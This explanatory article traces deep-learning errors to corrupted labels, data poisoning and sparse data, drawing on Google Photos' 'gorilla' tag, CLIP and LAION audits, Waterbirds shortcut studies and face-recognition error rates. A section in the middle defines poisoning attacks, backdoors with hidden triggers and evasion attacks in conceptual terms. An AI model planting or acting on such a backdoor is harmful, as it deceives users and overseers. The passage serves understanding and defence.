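# Data poisoning and sparse training data as causes of error in deep learning

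## How does training data decide what a deep learning system gets right?

Deep learning is a way of building computer programs from examples. To make a program that tells dogs from cats, engineers collect many photos of each, label every photo with the right answer, and run an algorithm that adjusts a large mathematical function until its answers match the labels. Such programs sort photos, transcribe speech and, in the case of language models, write text. Their mistakes often come from the examples. In 2015 Google Photos labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas, and in 2016 Microsoft's chatbot Tay repeated hateful language from its users. People often blame both failures on "bad data", a phrase that covers the separate problems of wrong examples and missing ones.

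### Examples, labels and loss

A classifier is a model that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) illustrates the task with CIFAR-10, a public collection of 60,000 small colour photos in ten classes, including cats, dogs, ships and trucks. An example is a photo paired with its class name, which is called the label. The model learns from a set of examples called the training set. A computer represents each CIFAR-10 photo as a list of 3,072 numbers (32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values each).

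A neural network is a model made of many simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable factors, called weights, adds up the results, and passes a new number to the next layer. "Deep" refers to the number of layers. In a classifier, the last layer produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the answer. Before training, the weights are random, so the answers are no better than chance.

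The idea of correcting the weights after a mistake is old. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, trace it to the Perceptron, a machine that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt devised in 1957. It read images through 400 photosensors and sorted them into two classes, and a small correction to its coefficients followed every misclassified image. Current networks have far more weights, but their training is still a long series of small corrections. To steer it, engineers need a single number for how wrong the model is. That number is the loss:

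$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $N$ is the number of examples in the training set, $x_i$ is the input of example $i$, and $y_i$ is its label. $\theta$ is the set of all the network's weights, and $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the network's output for that input. The function $\ell$ measures how far this output is from the label. Summing $\ell$ over all $N$ examples and dividing by $N$ gives its average.

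The usual choice of $\ell$ for classification is the cross-entropy loss, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists among the common loss functions. When each photo has one correct class, this loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the label. If the label is "dog" and the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.9, the loss on that photo is about 0.1. If the probability is 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. The standard training method, gradient descent, calculates for each weight whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it. Training repeats this step many times, usually on a small batch of examples at a time.

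The formula compares the output with the label $y_i$, whether or not that label is correct, so if someone has labelled a photo of a dog "cat", the network lowers its loss by answering "cat". The formula also gives every example the same weight in the average, $1/N$. If one kind of photo makes up one in 10,000 of the training set, a network that gets every such photo badly wrong, with a loss of 4.6 each, adds less than 0.0005 to the average. Correcting those errors therefore makes little difference until training has reduced the errors that add more to the average.

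### The next word as a label

A language model is a network that learns from text in the same way, with the next word as its label. (In practice the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) The tutorial *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) gives the example "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", where the label after "The quick brown fox" is "jumps" and the label after "The quick brown fox jumps" is "over". The loss is again minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the actual next word. Because the labels are already in the text, nobody has to add them by hand, so training sets can be very large. *Large Language Models* (2025) puts the typical size at between a hundred billion and a hundred trillion tokens.

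What would a model with the lowest possible loss look like? If the network could represent any function at all, the answer is a table of counts, as Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, sets out:

$$p(\text{next token} \mid \text{context}) = \frac{\text{times this token followed the context in the training data}}{\text{times the context occurred in the training data}}$$

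If a phrase occurs ten times in the training set and a false date follows it seven times, the ideal prediction gives the false date a probability of 0.7, regardless of how reliable each source is.

Real models follow these counts only in part. Izzo compared the counts with the predictions of Pythia, a family of research models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters whose training text is public. On 20% of the sampled passages the two agreed almost perfectly, differing by at most 0.0056 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Agreement generally rose with model size and the amount of training, but the gap stayed wide on many other passages. Izzo balanced the sample to include short and frequent strings, so the 20% does not describe ordinary text. Most strings of twenty tokens or more occur just once in the training set, and a sentence that does not occur there has no entry in the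 table, so a model has to base its prediction on other text.

Training a language model usually takes several stages. Pretraining, the first and by far the largest, uses a very general dataset. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as questions paired with good answers. Basic fine-tuning uses the same next-token loss as pretraining and changes only the data. One example among ten thousand contributes much more to the average loss than one among billions, so individual mistakes in a fine-tuning set affect the loss more. Builders of image classifiers often work in the same two stages, taking a network that someone else has pretrained and fine-tuning it on their own photos.

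### Training error and test error

Training lowers a model's loss, but users care about wrong answers. Training error is the share of wrong answers on the examples the model learned from, and test error is the share on new examples that engineers held back from training. The CIFAR-10 dataset, for example, has 50,000 photos for training and 10,000 for testing. A model with low training error and high test error overfits, meaning it has fitted its training examples without learning much that applies to others.

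Test error is the better guide, but it relies on the assumption, made in the theory that Sterkenburg and colleagues review, that training examples and new examples are independent draws from the same source. Engineers often create the test set by splitting off part of the data they already have, so the two sets have similar faults. If the same people labelled both sets and made the same mistake in each, the test counts that mistake as correct. If neither set contains photos of a certain group, the test error does not include errors on that group.

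Training error is a much weaker check on the data, as a classic experiment by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, they took CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a collection with about 1.3 million training photos in 1,000 classes, and replaced every training label with one drawn at random. The labels then had no relation to the photos, so one ship might be labelled "frog" and the next "truck". They trained well-known networks on this data without retuning the training settings. The table gives their results, converted from accuracy to error, for networks trained without the usual safeguards against overfitting.

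| Network and dataset | Labels | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | true | 0.0% | 14.3% |
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | random | 0.0% | 90.2% |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | true | 0.0% | 23.9% |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | random | 0.2% | 90.1% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | true | 0.5% | 40.2% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | random | 4.8% | 99.9% |

The networks trained on random labels did no better than guessing on test data, so they had learned nothing useful. Guessing gives a test error of 90% with ten classes and 99.9% with a thousand. Yet on CIFAR-10 their training error was practically the same as with true labels. They could only have achieved this by memorisation, which means learning the answer to a particular example that the rest of the data would not have taught. A low training error therefore does not prove that the labels are correct.

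Zhang and colleagues also ran the experiment with only some of the CIFAR-10 labels corrupted, a setup closer to ordinary datasets. The networks still fitted the training set perfectly at every level of corruption, but test error rose steadily towards 90% as corruption increased. The networks learned the remaining signal and memorised the noise. Training took longer with more noise, but even fully random labels slowed it by only a small constant factor.

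AlexNet could not fit the random labels once the researchers switched on weight decay, a common technique that penalises large weights, but the Inception networks mostly still could. The same networks did well on new photos when trained on good labels, so the experiment does not imply that networks memorise everything in that case. Researchers still disagree about why a model that can memorise pure noise generalises at all. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that the popular answer, a built-in preference for simple solutions, lacks a proof connecting it to good performance on new data.

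Random labels have no pattern, so a network can memorise them but cannot extend them to new photos in any consistent way. In this respect they are less harmful than human mistakes, which often do have a pattern. A labeller who believes that huskies are wolves will mislabel nearly every husky, and a network can learn that rule as easily as a true one.

### Corrupted data and sparse data

Corrupted data are training examples whose content or label is wrong, whether by accident or by intent. Label noise means accidental wrong labels, such as a tired worker's slip or a labeller's honest mistake about a husky. Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data to change what a model learns. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), which sets out terminology for the US standards agency NIST, describes the poisoner as someone who controls a subset of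 the training data and inserts or modifies examples in it.

An attacker can poison training data without changing any labels. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, distinguish attacks that change only labels, attacks that change only inputs, and attacks that change both or fabricate whole examples. When an attacker slightly alters a photo but keeps its correct label, a person who checks the labels will find nothing wrong. A dog labelled "cat" affects the loss in the same way whether a careless worker or an attacker mislabelled it. But an attacker can choose the examples that do the most damage instead of leaving that to chance.

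Training data are sparse when they include too few examples of a group, class or fact for the model to learn it reliably, even if every example is correct. A collection of a billion photos can still contain only a handful that show a rare dog breed.

Many well-known attacks on AI systems involve neither poisoned nor sparse training data. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the input to a model that has already been trained on sound data. Vassilev and colleagues mention altered stop signs that image classifiers took for speed limit signs. The classifier answers correctly again once the alteration is removed, because its weights never changed. Poisoning, by contrast, changes the weights themselves, so every copy of the model has the fault. A backdoor is learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. The attacker therefore has to poison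 the training data first and later place the trigger in the input.

It can be hard to tell from a model's answers whether its training data was corrupted or sparse. For example, a phone app that sorts animal photos might file a picture of a Shiba Inu, a Japanese dog with a reddish coat and pointed ears, under "fox".

Suppose a training set of 100,000 photos contains 500 Shibas, and labellers who did not know the breed marked 400 of them "fox". If the network cannot tell those 400 from the other 100, it minimizes its loss on Shibas by giving "fox" a probability of 0.8 for each one. Its "fox" answers for the 400 mislabelled photos count as correct when training error is measured. If the same people labelled the test photos, most of its mistakes on Shibas will be missing from the test error too. An attacker who wanted the network to misidentify Shibas could have produced the same dataset.

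The other version has only five Shibas, all correctly labelled "dog", and 10,000 foxes. Reddish coats and pointed ears go with "fox" almost everywhere in the data. A large network can memorise the five exceptions and reach a training error of zero, yet still classify a sixth Shiba as "fox", because its photo may look more like the many foxes than like any of the five dogs. A test set with the same mix of animals would contain one Shiba in every 20,000 photos, so misclassifying Shibas would barely raise the test error.

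The dog's owner sees the same wrong word either way. To find the cause, an engineer has to count the Shibas in the training set and read their labels. Relabelling 400 photos would fix the first app, while more photos from the same labellers would repeat the mistake. The second app has nothing to relabel, so someone has to photograph Shibas. A training set can also have both faults. If it has five Shibas and the labellers marked three of them "fox", correcting the labels would still leave the app with only five Shiba photos to learn from.

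## Why did image classifiers label people as animals?

### What happened in Google Photos

Google released Photos as a separate app in May 2015. It sorted users' pictures by what they showed, so people could search for a place, object or animal without tagging anything themselves. On 28 June, Jacky Alciné, a 22-year-old web developer in Brooklyn, was looking through his pictures. He recalled in WNYC's *Why Google 'Thought' This Black Woman Was a Gorilla* (2015) that the app had correctly recognised his brother's graduation but had filed a series of photos of himself and a friend at a concert under "gorillas". Both are Black, and racists have long used the word as an insult.

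Alciné posted screenshots on Twitter and added that the label appeared only on his photos with this friend. PetaPixel's *Google’s Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023) recounts that he also asked Google what kind of sample images it had used. Tweets collected in Business Insider's *A major flaw in Google's algorithm allegedly tagged two black people's faces* show that Yonatan Zunger, Google's chief architect of social products, answered in less than two hours and asked for permission to examine the account's data. According to USA Today's *Google Photos labeled black people 'gorillas'* (2015), the first fix did not work, so Google stopped giving any photo the "gorilla" tag. WNYC reports that the problem was resolved 14 hours after the complaint. A Google spokeswoman said the company was "appalled and genuinely sorry".

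### How strong is the evidence for sparse data?

The New York Times' *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023) gave the most direct answer to Alciné's question, eight years later. Two former Google employees who had worked on the technology told the newspaper that the company had put too few photos of Black people in the training set. They also said that Google had missed the problem because it asked too few employees to try the feature before release.

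These two people were in a position to know, and their account is plausible. Sparse data can produce this kind of error, just as an app trained on five Shibas and 10,000 foxes can call a sixth Shiba a fox. But the newspaper does not name them, and their account includes neither a count of the photos nor an experiment showing that adding the missing ones removed the error. A Google spokesman, Michael Marconi, said that the company had since improved its technology by "diversifying our image datasets", which is consistent with their account but does not confirm it.

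Zunger's emphasis was different in The Guardian's *Google says sorry for racist auto-tag in photo app* (2015), where he mentioned obscured faces and the need to process contrast differently for different skin tones and lighting. A camera sets its exposure for the whole scene, so a dark-skinned face in a dim concert hall can come out with little visible detail. Alciné's observation that the app mislabelled the concert photos but sorted the graduation photos correctly gives this some support. The two explanations are compatible, though. A network trained on many dark-skinned faces in poor light would have had similar examples to draw on, so bad exposure may have caused the errors only because such examples were rare.

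Zunger also said that the software had previously tagged people of all races as dogs, for similar reasons. He gave no error rates, so it is impossible to tell whether Black users were mislabeled as animals more often or only in a more insulting way.

A classifier can assign only the labels its builders give it. The label "gorilla" is sensible in an app that sorts zoo pictures but dangerous if the app also sorts pictures of people. Zunger said Google was working on "words to be careful about in photos of people", which suggests that the app was released without an adequate safeguard of that kind.

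Standard training with cross-entropy loss penalizes a network for giving the correct label too little probability, regardless of how it divides the rest among the wrong labels. If a photo shows a person and the network gives "person" a probability of 0.1, the loss is 2.3 whether the other 0.9 goes to "statue" or to "gorilla". If Google used this loss without adjustment, training did not penalize the insulting mistake more than the harmless one. Any tests the company ran also failed to stop the error, and an average error rate counts both mistakes equally.

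The label is the most certain of these contributors, because the app could not have made this mistake without it. Two insiders attested to the shortage of photos. The evidence for the role of exposure is an engineer's remarks within days of the complaint, and nobody has published a measurement that would separate its effect from that of the shortage.

### Similar errors in other products

A month before Alciné's complaint, the photo-sharing site Flickr introduced automatic tags, which labeled a portrait of a Black man "ape" and "animal", according to PetaPixel's *Flickr Fixing ‘Racist’ Auto-Tagging Feature After Black Man Mislabeled ‘Ape’* (2015). The Independent's *Flickr’s auto-tagging feature goes awry, accidentally tags black people as apes* reported that the system also gave a white woman the same tags and labeled a gate at the Dachau concentration camp a "jungle gym". Flickr acknowledged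 "inaccurate auto-tags" but gave no cause. The case is weak evidence that the training data lacked Black faces in particular, because the few known errors also involve a white woman and a gate, and could equally come from a system that was poor at many things.

Some years later, Google had the same problem with its Nest home-security camera, which was meant to distinguish familiar visitors from strangers. A person familiar with the incident told The New York Times that the camera mistook some Black people for animals during internal testing, and that Google fixed the fault before customers had the product. The newspaper does not give a cause. The incident shows that testing on Black people can catch such errors, and former Photos employees said such testing was missing in 2015.

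Facebook's recommendation feature asked viewers of a newspaper's video, which showed Black men in a dispute with a white man, whether they wanted to "keep seeing videos about Primates". Michigan Public's *Facebook Apologizes After Its AI Labels Black Men As 'Primates'* (2021) reports that the video had been online for more than a year when a former employee publicised the prompt. Facebook apologised, switched off the feature and said that it was investigating the cause. Its response does not establish whether an image classifier had misread the video.

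In the most recent case, William Damien wrote in PetaPixel's *Dear Apple Photos* in 2025 that a search for "dog" on his iPhone returned a portrait of his late grandmother, who was Ghanaian. The search did not return other photos of her in the same library. Damien had edited the portrait in black and white to set her dark skin against a white shirt, and he suspects that this contrast caused the error. His explanation resembles the one Zunger gave ten years before, but he does not report testing it with an unedited copy.

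Google Photos is the only case in which someone with inside knowledge has publicly blamed the training set. The cases are also weak evidence because people report the errors that offend, and nobody knows how many photos the same systems sorted correctly, or how often they mistook white people for animals without anyone complaining. To compare error rates between groups, researchers have to run one model on a fixed set of faces.

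### What audits of CLIP found

In 2021, OpenAI tested whether its own model CLIP would label people as animals. CLIP learns from pairs of images and text instead of from a fixed list of classes. The user supplies any class names, and CLIP picks the best match for the image. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) reports the results for 10,000 photos from FairFace, a collection of faces balanced by race, gender and age. The available labels were 14 combinations of race and gender, plus seven inappropriate ones: "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee", "orangutan", "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person". CLIP assigned one of the four non-human labels to 4.9% of the photos, and the rate differed widely by race.

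| FairFace category | Non-human label | Crime-related label |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 14.4% | 16.4% |
| Indian | 7.6% | 24.4% |
| White | 5.5% | 24.9% |
| Latino | 3.7% | 10.8% |
| Middle Eastern | 2.0% | 19.7% |
| Southeast Asian | 1.9% | 4.4% |
| East Asian | 0.0% | 1.3% |

The confidence interval for Black faces runs from 12.6% to 16.4%, so chance does not explain the difference from the other groups. This is much better evidence of a racial difference than any of the product cases. It is less clear that a shortage of photos caused the difference. If scarcity alone set the rate, CLIP's training data would have to contain fewer white faces than East Asian ones, which is unlikely for a collection gathered from the web with written queries. CLIP was also about as good at recognising the gender of Black people (96.7% correct) as of white people (95.9%). A model trained on too few dark-skinned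 faces should have done worse on that task too.

In *Evaluating CLIP*, a follow-up from OpenAI, Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues (2021) found that the choice of labels had a large effect on how often CLIP gave people crime-related or non-human labels. Young people often received these labels, and the original list had no label for children. When the researchers added "child" to the list, without changing the model or its training data, the share of three- to nine-year-olds given one of these labels fell from 35.0% to 4.3%. The share fell from 29.5% to 14.7% among those aged 10 to 19 and barely changed for people in their twenties. The researchers broke this result down by age and not by race, so it is unknown how much of the gap for Black faces would remain with a better list. They conclude that whoever writes the list of classes can shift a model's biases, and they stress that developers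 with no expertise in the matter can now write one.

That warning also applies to the audit. An ordinary photo app would not use a list in which half the extra options are accusations. The rates measure CLIP's errors when it is given such a list, so they are more useful for comparing groups than for predicting how often a user would see such an error.

### Did more data help?

In *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023), Birhane and colleagues tested the obvious remedy for a shortage of examples, a bigger dataset. They compared two CLIP-style models, one trained on 400 million image-caption pairs and the other on 2 billion, using LAION, a family of public datasets collected from the web. Both models classified portraits from the Chicago Face Database, a research collection, using the label "human being" and a set of demeaning alternatives.

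Training on the larger dataset gave worse results. The score for "human being" fell from 0.186 to 0.094, and most of the remaining probability went to "criminal" and "suspicious person". The share of Black women whose top label was "criminal" rose from 21.2% to 41.3%. The low scores for "human being" are less shocking than they look, because the labels compete for probability and a criminal is also a human being. The change between the two models is harder to dismiss, because both classified the same portraits using the same labels.

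In 2024, Birhane and colleagues revisited whether dataset size caused these errors, using 14 models, and found a less uniform effect that depended on the model. According to the summary of their results in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), increasing the dataset from 400 million to 2 billion pairs raised the probability of "criminal" by 65% for Black men and 69% for Latino men in some large models, but lowered it in some smaller ones.

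Whether more data helps also depends on what it contains. The same summary cites a finding that hateful content is more prevalent in the larger LAION set than in the smaller one. Collecting more of the web adds photos of people from every group, which can relieve a shortage of examples, but it also adds the text beside those photos, and hateful captions can teach the model an insult. The balance between useful examples and hateful captions can't be determined from a total of 2 billion pairs.

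The increases concern the word "criminal", so they do not show whether confusion with animals became more or less common. The measurements are also of CLIP-style research models from 2021 to 2024, and do not provide error rates for the systems now in phones and chatbots.

### When the label is a slur

Insiders said the Google Photos training set was missing photos of Black people, and nobody has claimed that it contained such photos labeled "gorilla". Some other widely used datasets had plenty of photos of people, but with insults as labels.

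The clearest example is 80 Million Tiny Images, a dataset that researchers at MIT and New York University published in 2008. They ran every non-abstract noun in WordNet, a dictionary database of English, through seven image search engines and labeled each downloaded picture with the search word. This produced 79.3 million pictures in 75,062 classes, too many to check by hand. WordNet includes slurs, so the program searched for those too and used them as labels. Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane drew attention to the racist and misogynistic labels in 2020. The creators then withdrew the dataset and asked other researchers to delete their copies.

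CIFAR-10's photos come from this collection. Its makers considered the original labels unreliable and had the photos relabeled, so its ten classes of animals and vehicles do not include the slurs.

ImageNet also took its class names from WordNet. The 1,000-class version that most researchers train on contains mainly animals and objects, but the full collection had thousands of categories for people. Many were insults or described traits that no photo can show, such as a person's character. ImageNet's builders later removed a large share of these categories.

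A network learns a slur from such labels just as it would learn "fox" from the mislabelled Shibas. In this case, anyone with a copy of the dataset can see the cause by reading the class names.

CLIP and the LAION models are harder to diagnose because their training labels are free text. If one of them labels a Black person's face as an ape, the cause could be racist captions in the training data, too few ordinary captions, or a list of classes with no better match. Auditors cannot determine which cause is responsible from the models' outputs alone.

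### The dispute over removing the label

Google immediately removed the word "gorilla" and was still blocking it in 2018, when Wired's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* described a test of the app with 40,000 images. Searches for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey" returned nothing, and Google confirmed that it blocked all four words. Searches for baboons, gibbons, marmosets and orangutans still worked.

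Five years later The New York Times tried again with 44 images of people, animals and everyday objects. Google Photos found cats and kangaroos but no longer found baboons or orangutans either. Lemurs were the only primates it recognised. Marconi said Google had stopped the app from labelling anything as a monkey or ape because the benefit "does not outweigh the risk of harm". Apple's app gave almost the same results, except that a search for "gorilla" found a picture of Gorilla Tape, which had its name printed on it. Apple declined to comment. Microsoft's OneDrive found none of the animals, and Amazon Photos answered a search for gorillas with many kinds of primates.

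Google has changed the product since that test. *Improved search in Google Photos* (Aspinall, 2024) announced searches in everyday language and early access to Ask Photos, a search feature that uses Google's Gemini models. *Google Photos users frustrated by new Gemini AI search feature* (Shah, 2026) reports complaints about inaccurate results. These complaints are anecdotal and do not establish whether Google still blocks the primate words.

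Margaret Mitchell, who co-founded Google's Ethical AI group and worked with the Photos team after the incident, defended the removal, "at least for a while". Few people need to search for a gorilla, she argued, and a wrong label perpetuates a harmful stereotype. Her reasoning can be written as a rule. Let $p$ be the probability that a photo shows a gorilla and not a person, $b$ the benefit of a correct tag and $h$ the harm of a wrong one. The tag is worth applying only if the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm:

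$$p\,b > (1-p)\,h \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{h}{b+h}$$

If the harm is a thousand times the benefit, the app should apply the tag only when $p$ is above 0.999. The threshold approaches 1 as the harm grows, and a threshold of 1 is equivalent to removing the label. The rule also assumes that the network's probabilities are right, which is least safe to assume for people who barely appear in the training set.

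The number of photos involved strengthens Mitchell's case. Google Photos had 500 million users in 2018. If each stored 1,000 photos of people, an error rate of one in a billion would still produce 500 wrong tags. Mitchell pointed out that a single wrong tag can do great social damage.

Vicente Ordóñez, a computer vision researcher at Rice University, objected that the underlying problem matters beyond this one label, asking, "How can we trust this software for other scenarios?" Removing a label doesn't change the network's weights, so whatever caused it to label a face "ape" is still there, and the next-best label may be no better. For example, when PetaPixel looked at Flickr's portrait in May 2015, the "ape" tag was gone but "animal" remained.

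Ordóñez also suspected that by 2023 Google and Apple could tell primates from people but kept the block to protect their reputations. A test of Google Lens, a visual search tool, gives some support to this. When shown a gorilla, Lens did not name it but returned pictures of other gorillas. The software could therefore match the animal, though that is easier than never mistaking a person for a gorilla.

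The two positions conflict less than they seem to, since Mitchell supported removing the label as a temporary measure and Ordóñez wanted the fault repaired. Google says it has diversified its training images, but because the label is still blocked, outsiders cannot check whether the error is gone, and the former employees' explanation remains untested.

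## How does too little data about a group lead to wrong classifications?

Researchers can test whether a shortage of photos causes errors like the "gorilla" label by building training sets with known contents and counting the errors for each subgroup. A subgroup is a set of examples that share a feature, such as photos of people with dark skin.

### A small group has little effect on the average

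Suppose a classifier learns from 9,900 photos of group A and 100 of group B, and gets 2% of the A photos and 40% of the B photos wrong. It makes 198 mistakes on A and 40 on B. The overall error is the average of the two rates, weighted by each group's share of the photos:

$$0.99 \times 2\% + 0.01 \times 40\% = 2.38\%$$

The classifier is 97.6% accurate overall, so someone who looks only at the total would miss that it gets 40% of B photos wrong. Halving B's error to 20% lowers the total error to 2.18%, an improvement of only 0.2 percentage points. Cutting A's error from 2% to 1.8% improves the total by about the same amount.

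A large group contributes more to the average loss than a small one, so training favours the large group whenever the network cannot fit every example. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) demonstrated this in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* with CelebA, a collection of celebrity photos. They trained a network to tell blond hair from dark hair and divided the photos into four groups by hair colour and gender. Blond men were the smallest group, with 1,387 of the 162,770 training photos. When a strong penalty on large weights kept the network from memorising every photo, the network classified 95.7% of the training photos correctly but only 40.4% of those in its worst group.

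With the usual, much weaker penalty, the network got at least 99.9% of the training photos right in every group. Its loss on the small groups was therefore close to zero, and giving them more weight would have changed little. Yet on new photos its accuracy was 94.8% on average and 41.1% in the worst group. So the low weight of small groups in the average loss cannot be the only reason the network does badly on them.

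The small group can also be one of the classes, a situation called class imbalance. For example, a training set might contain 9,900 photos of dogs and 100 of wolves, where half the wolf photos (50) and 5% of the dog photos (495) show a grey animal too far away to identify. The network minimises its loss by giving "wolf" a probability of 50/545, about 9%, for all these distant animals, so it classifies them all as dogs and gets half the wolves wrong. Every label is correct, and "dog" is the best guess wherever wolves are this rare. In a wildlife park with as many wolves as dogs, however, the right probability of "wolf" for the same picture would be about 91%.

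### Few examples leave the boundary uncertain

A classifier divides all possible photos into regions, one for each class. If the training set has thousands of examples of a group, a misplaced boundary would misclassify many of them and raise the loss, so training moves it. If there are only a handful, many different boundaries classify every one correctly and have practically the same loss. The boundary the network learns then depends on accidents, such as its random starting weights and the peculiarities of those few photos, so a new photo from the group can easily fall on the wrong side.

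When a group has few training photos, a network's accuracy on that group drops more from training photos to new ones. In one network that Sagawa and colleagues trained on pictures of birds, accuracy fell by 15.4 percentage points for the smallest group and by 1.0 point for the largest. They had trained this network to do well on the group it classified worst, so the small group's low weight in an average cannot explain the difference.

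They approximate the drop for a group with $n_g$ training examples by a simple formula:

$$\text{expected gap} \approx \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}$$

Here $C$ is a constant that engineers choose by experiment. With the 9,900 photos of A and the 100 of B, the formula makes B's gap about ten times as large as A's. Halving the gap takes four times as many examples. The formula is a rule of thumb borrowed from learning theory, and the number of examples needed for a rare thing also depends on how hard it is to recognise.

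Sparse data also make the problem harder to measure. A test set of 1,000 photos with the same mix would contain only ten of group B. If the classifier gets four of them wrong, its measured error rate for group B is 40%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 74%. An engineer could not tell from this test whether the classifier is tolerable for group B or worse than a coin toss.

### Shortcuts that work for the majority

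Sometimes a network fits the large groups with a rule that is wrong for the small ones. To study this, Sagawa and colleagues built a dataset called Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photos and pasting them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The network had to classify each bird as a waterbird, such as a gull or pelican, or a landbird. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appeared on water and 95% of landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed a waterbird on land.

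The background matches the label in 95% of these pictures, so a network can classify them correctly with a rule that uses the background and ignores the bird. Such a rule is called a shortcut or a spurious correlation. A network that has learned it can then memorise the few exceptions. The trained network classified every training picture correctly, in all four groups. On new pictures its average accuracy was 97.3%, but in the worst group it was 60.0%, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing.

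The researchers also tested a network after a single pass through the training set, before it had time to memorise much. It got 86.2% of the training pictures right but only 7.1% in the worst group. Random guessing would have got about half of that group right, so the network must have been applying a rule that failed on these pictures. That rule was probably based on the background, though class imbalance may have contributed. If 56 pictures are 5% of the waterbirds, the training set has about 1,100 waterbirds and 3,700 landbirds, so "landbird" was the safer guess even without considering the background.

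The same pattern appeared in CelebA and in MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. A language model had to decide whether the second sentence in each pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" occur mostly in the contradictions, so the model can use them as a shortcut for identifying contradictions.

| Dataset | Training examples | Smallest group | Average test accuracy | Worst-group test accuracy |
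|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| CelebA | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI | 206,175 | 1,521 sentences that follow despite a negation | 82.5% | 65.7% |

The smallest group in CelebA has about 25 times as many examples as the smallest group in Waterbirds, yet worst-group accuracy is lower on CelebA. More examples do not help much if a shortcut remains easier to learn than the intended rule. The standard network also did not use all the information in the Waterbirds pictures. When the researchers trained it on each group equally often and stopped training early, worst-group accuracy rose to 88.0% without any new pictures.

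A good score on a small group can still depend on very few kinds of example. The minority group in the Waterbirds dataset, waterbirds on land, contains several smaller groups, some rarer than others. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of bird species within this minority group. A training method called PDE, which had done slightly better than the paper's own method on the original dataset, then lost about 34.7% of its worst-group accuracy.

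Networks can also learn shortcuts from medical images. Sagawa and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Badgeley and colleagues in which a network predicted hip fractures from confounding facts about patients and their care. These facts were correlated with fractures in the hospital's data but were not visible damage to the bone. Such a network may do well on average in that hospital and still miss a fracture in a patient whose circumstances are unusual.

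### Errors by group in face analysis

Audits of finished products first drew wide attention to these gaps. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial programs that guessed a person's gender from a photo. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one existing face collection and 86.2% of another, so the researchers assembled a new set balanced by gender and skin type. Error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. The audit showed a large gap in products of that time, but it did not examine the photos they had learned from.

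In face recognition, a network turns each face into a list of numbers, and a program compares two lists to calculate a similarity score. If the score is above a chosen threshold, the program reports a match. A network trained on few faces from a group may not have learned which features distinguish people in that group. It then gives different people similar lists, which makes false positives (matches between two different people) more likely.

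NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, which reports results from the agency's continuing tests, lists under-representation in training data as a possible cause of such false positives. The agency measures them by comparing high-quality portraits of two people of the same sex, age group and region of birth, so poor photography is unlikely to explain the differences between groups. False negatives depend much more on the photo and become more common when dark skin is under-exposed, a problem Google's engineer mentioned after the "gorilla" incident.

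In 2019 NIST tested nearly 200 face recognition algorithms on more than 18 million photos. According to *The Impact of Racial Distribution in Training Data on Face Recognition Bias* (Kolla and Savadamuthu, 2022), false positive rates differed between groups by a factor of 10 to 100, and false negative rates by a factor of 3 at most. False positive rates were highest for East African, West African and East Asian faces and lowest for Eastern European ones. However, many algorithms from Chinese developers had lower false positive rates on East Asian faces. These developers probably trained on more East Asian faces, which would support the explanation that too little training data causes such errors, but their algorithms may have differed in other ways.

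The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the Cognitec algorithm that British police use to search the Police National Database. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), police run about 25,000 of these searches a month against about 19 million custody photos. The laboratory used photos of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 custody photos, with equal numbers from six combinations of ethnicity and gender. It counted a search as a false positive if the search returned a match for someone who was not in the database.

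| Group | False positives, threshold 0.7 | False positives, threshold 0.8 | Correct matches, threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 71.6% | 9.9% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 26.8% | 0.4% | 83.0% |
| Asian women | 48.0% | 3.0% | 96.9% |
| Asian men | 38.6% | 5.3% | 99.0% |
| White women | 14.9% | 0.1% | 92.1% |
| White men | 8.4% | 0.0% | 90.5% |

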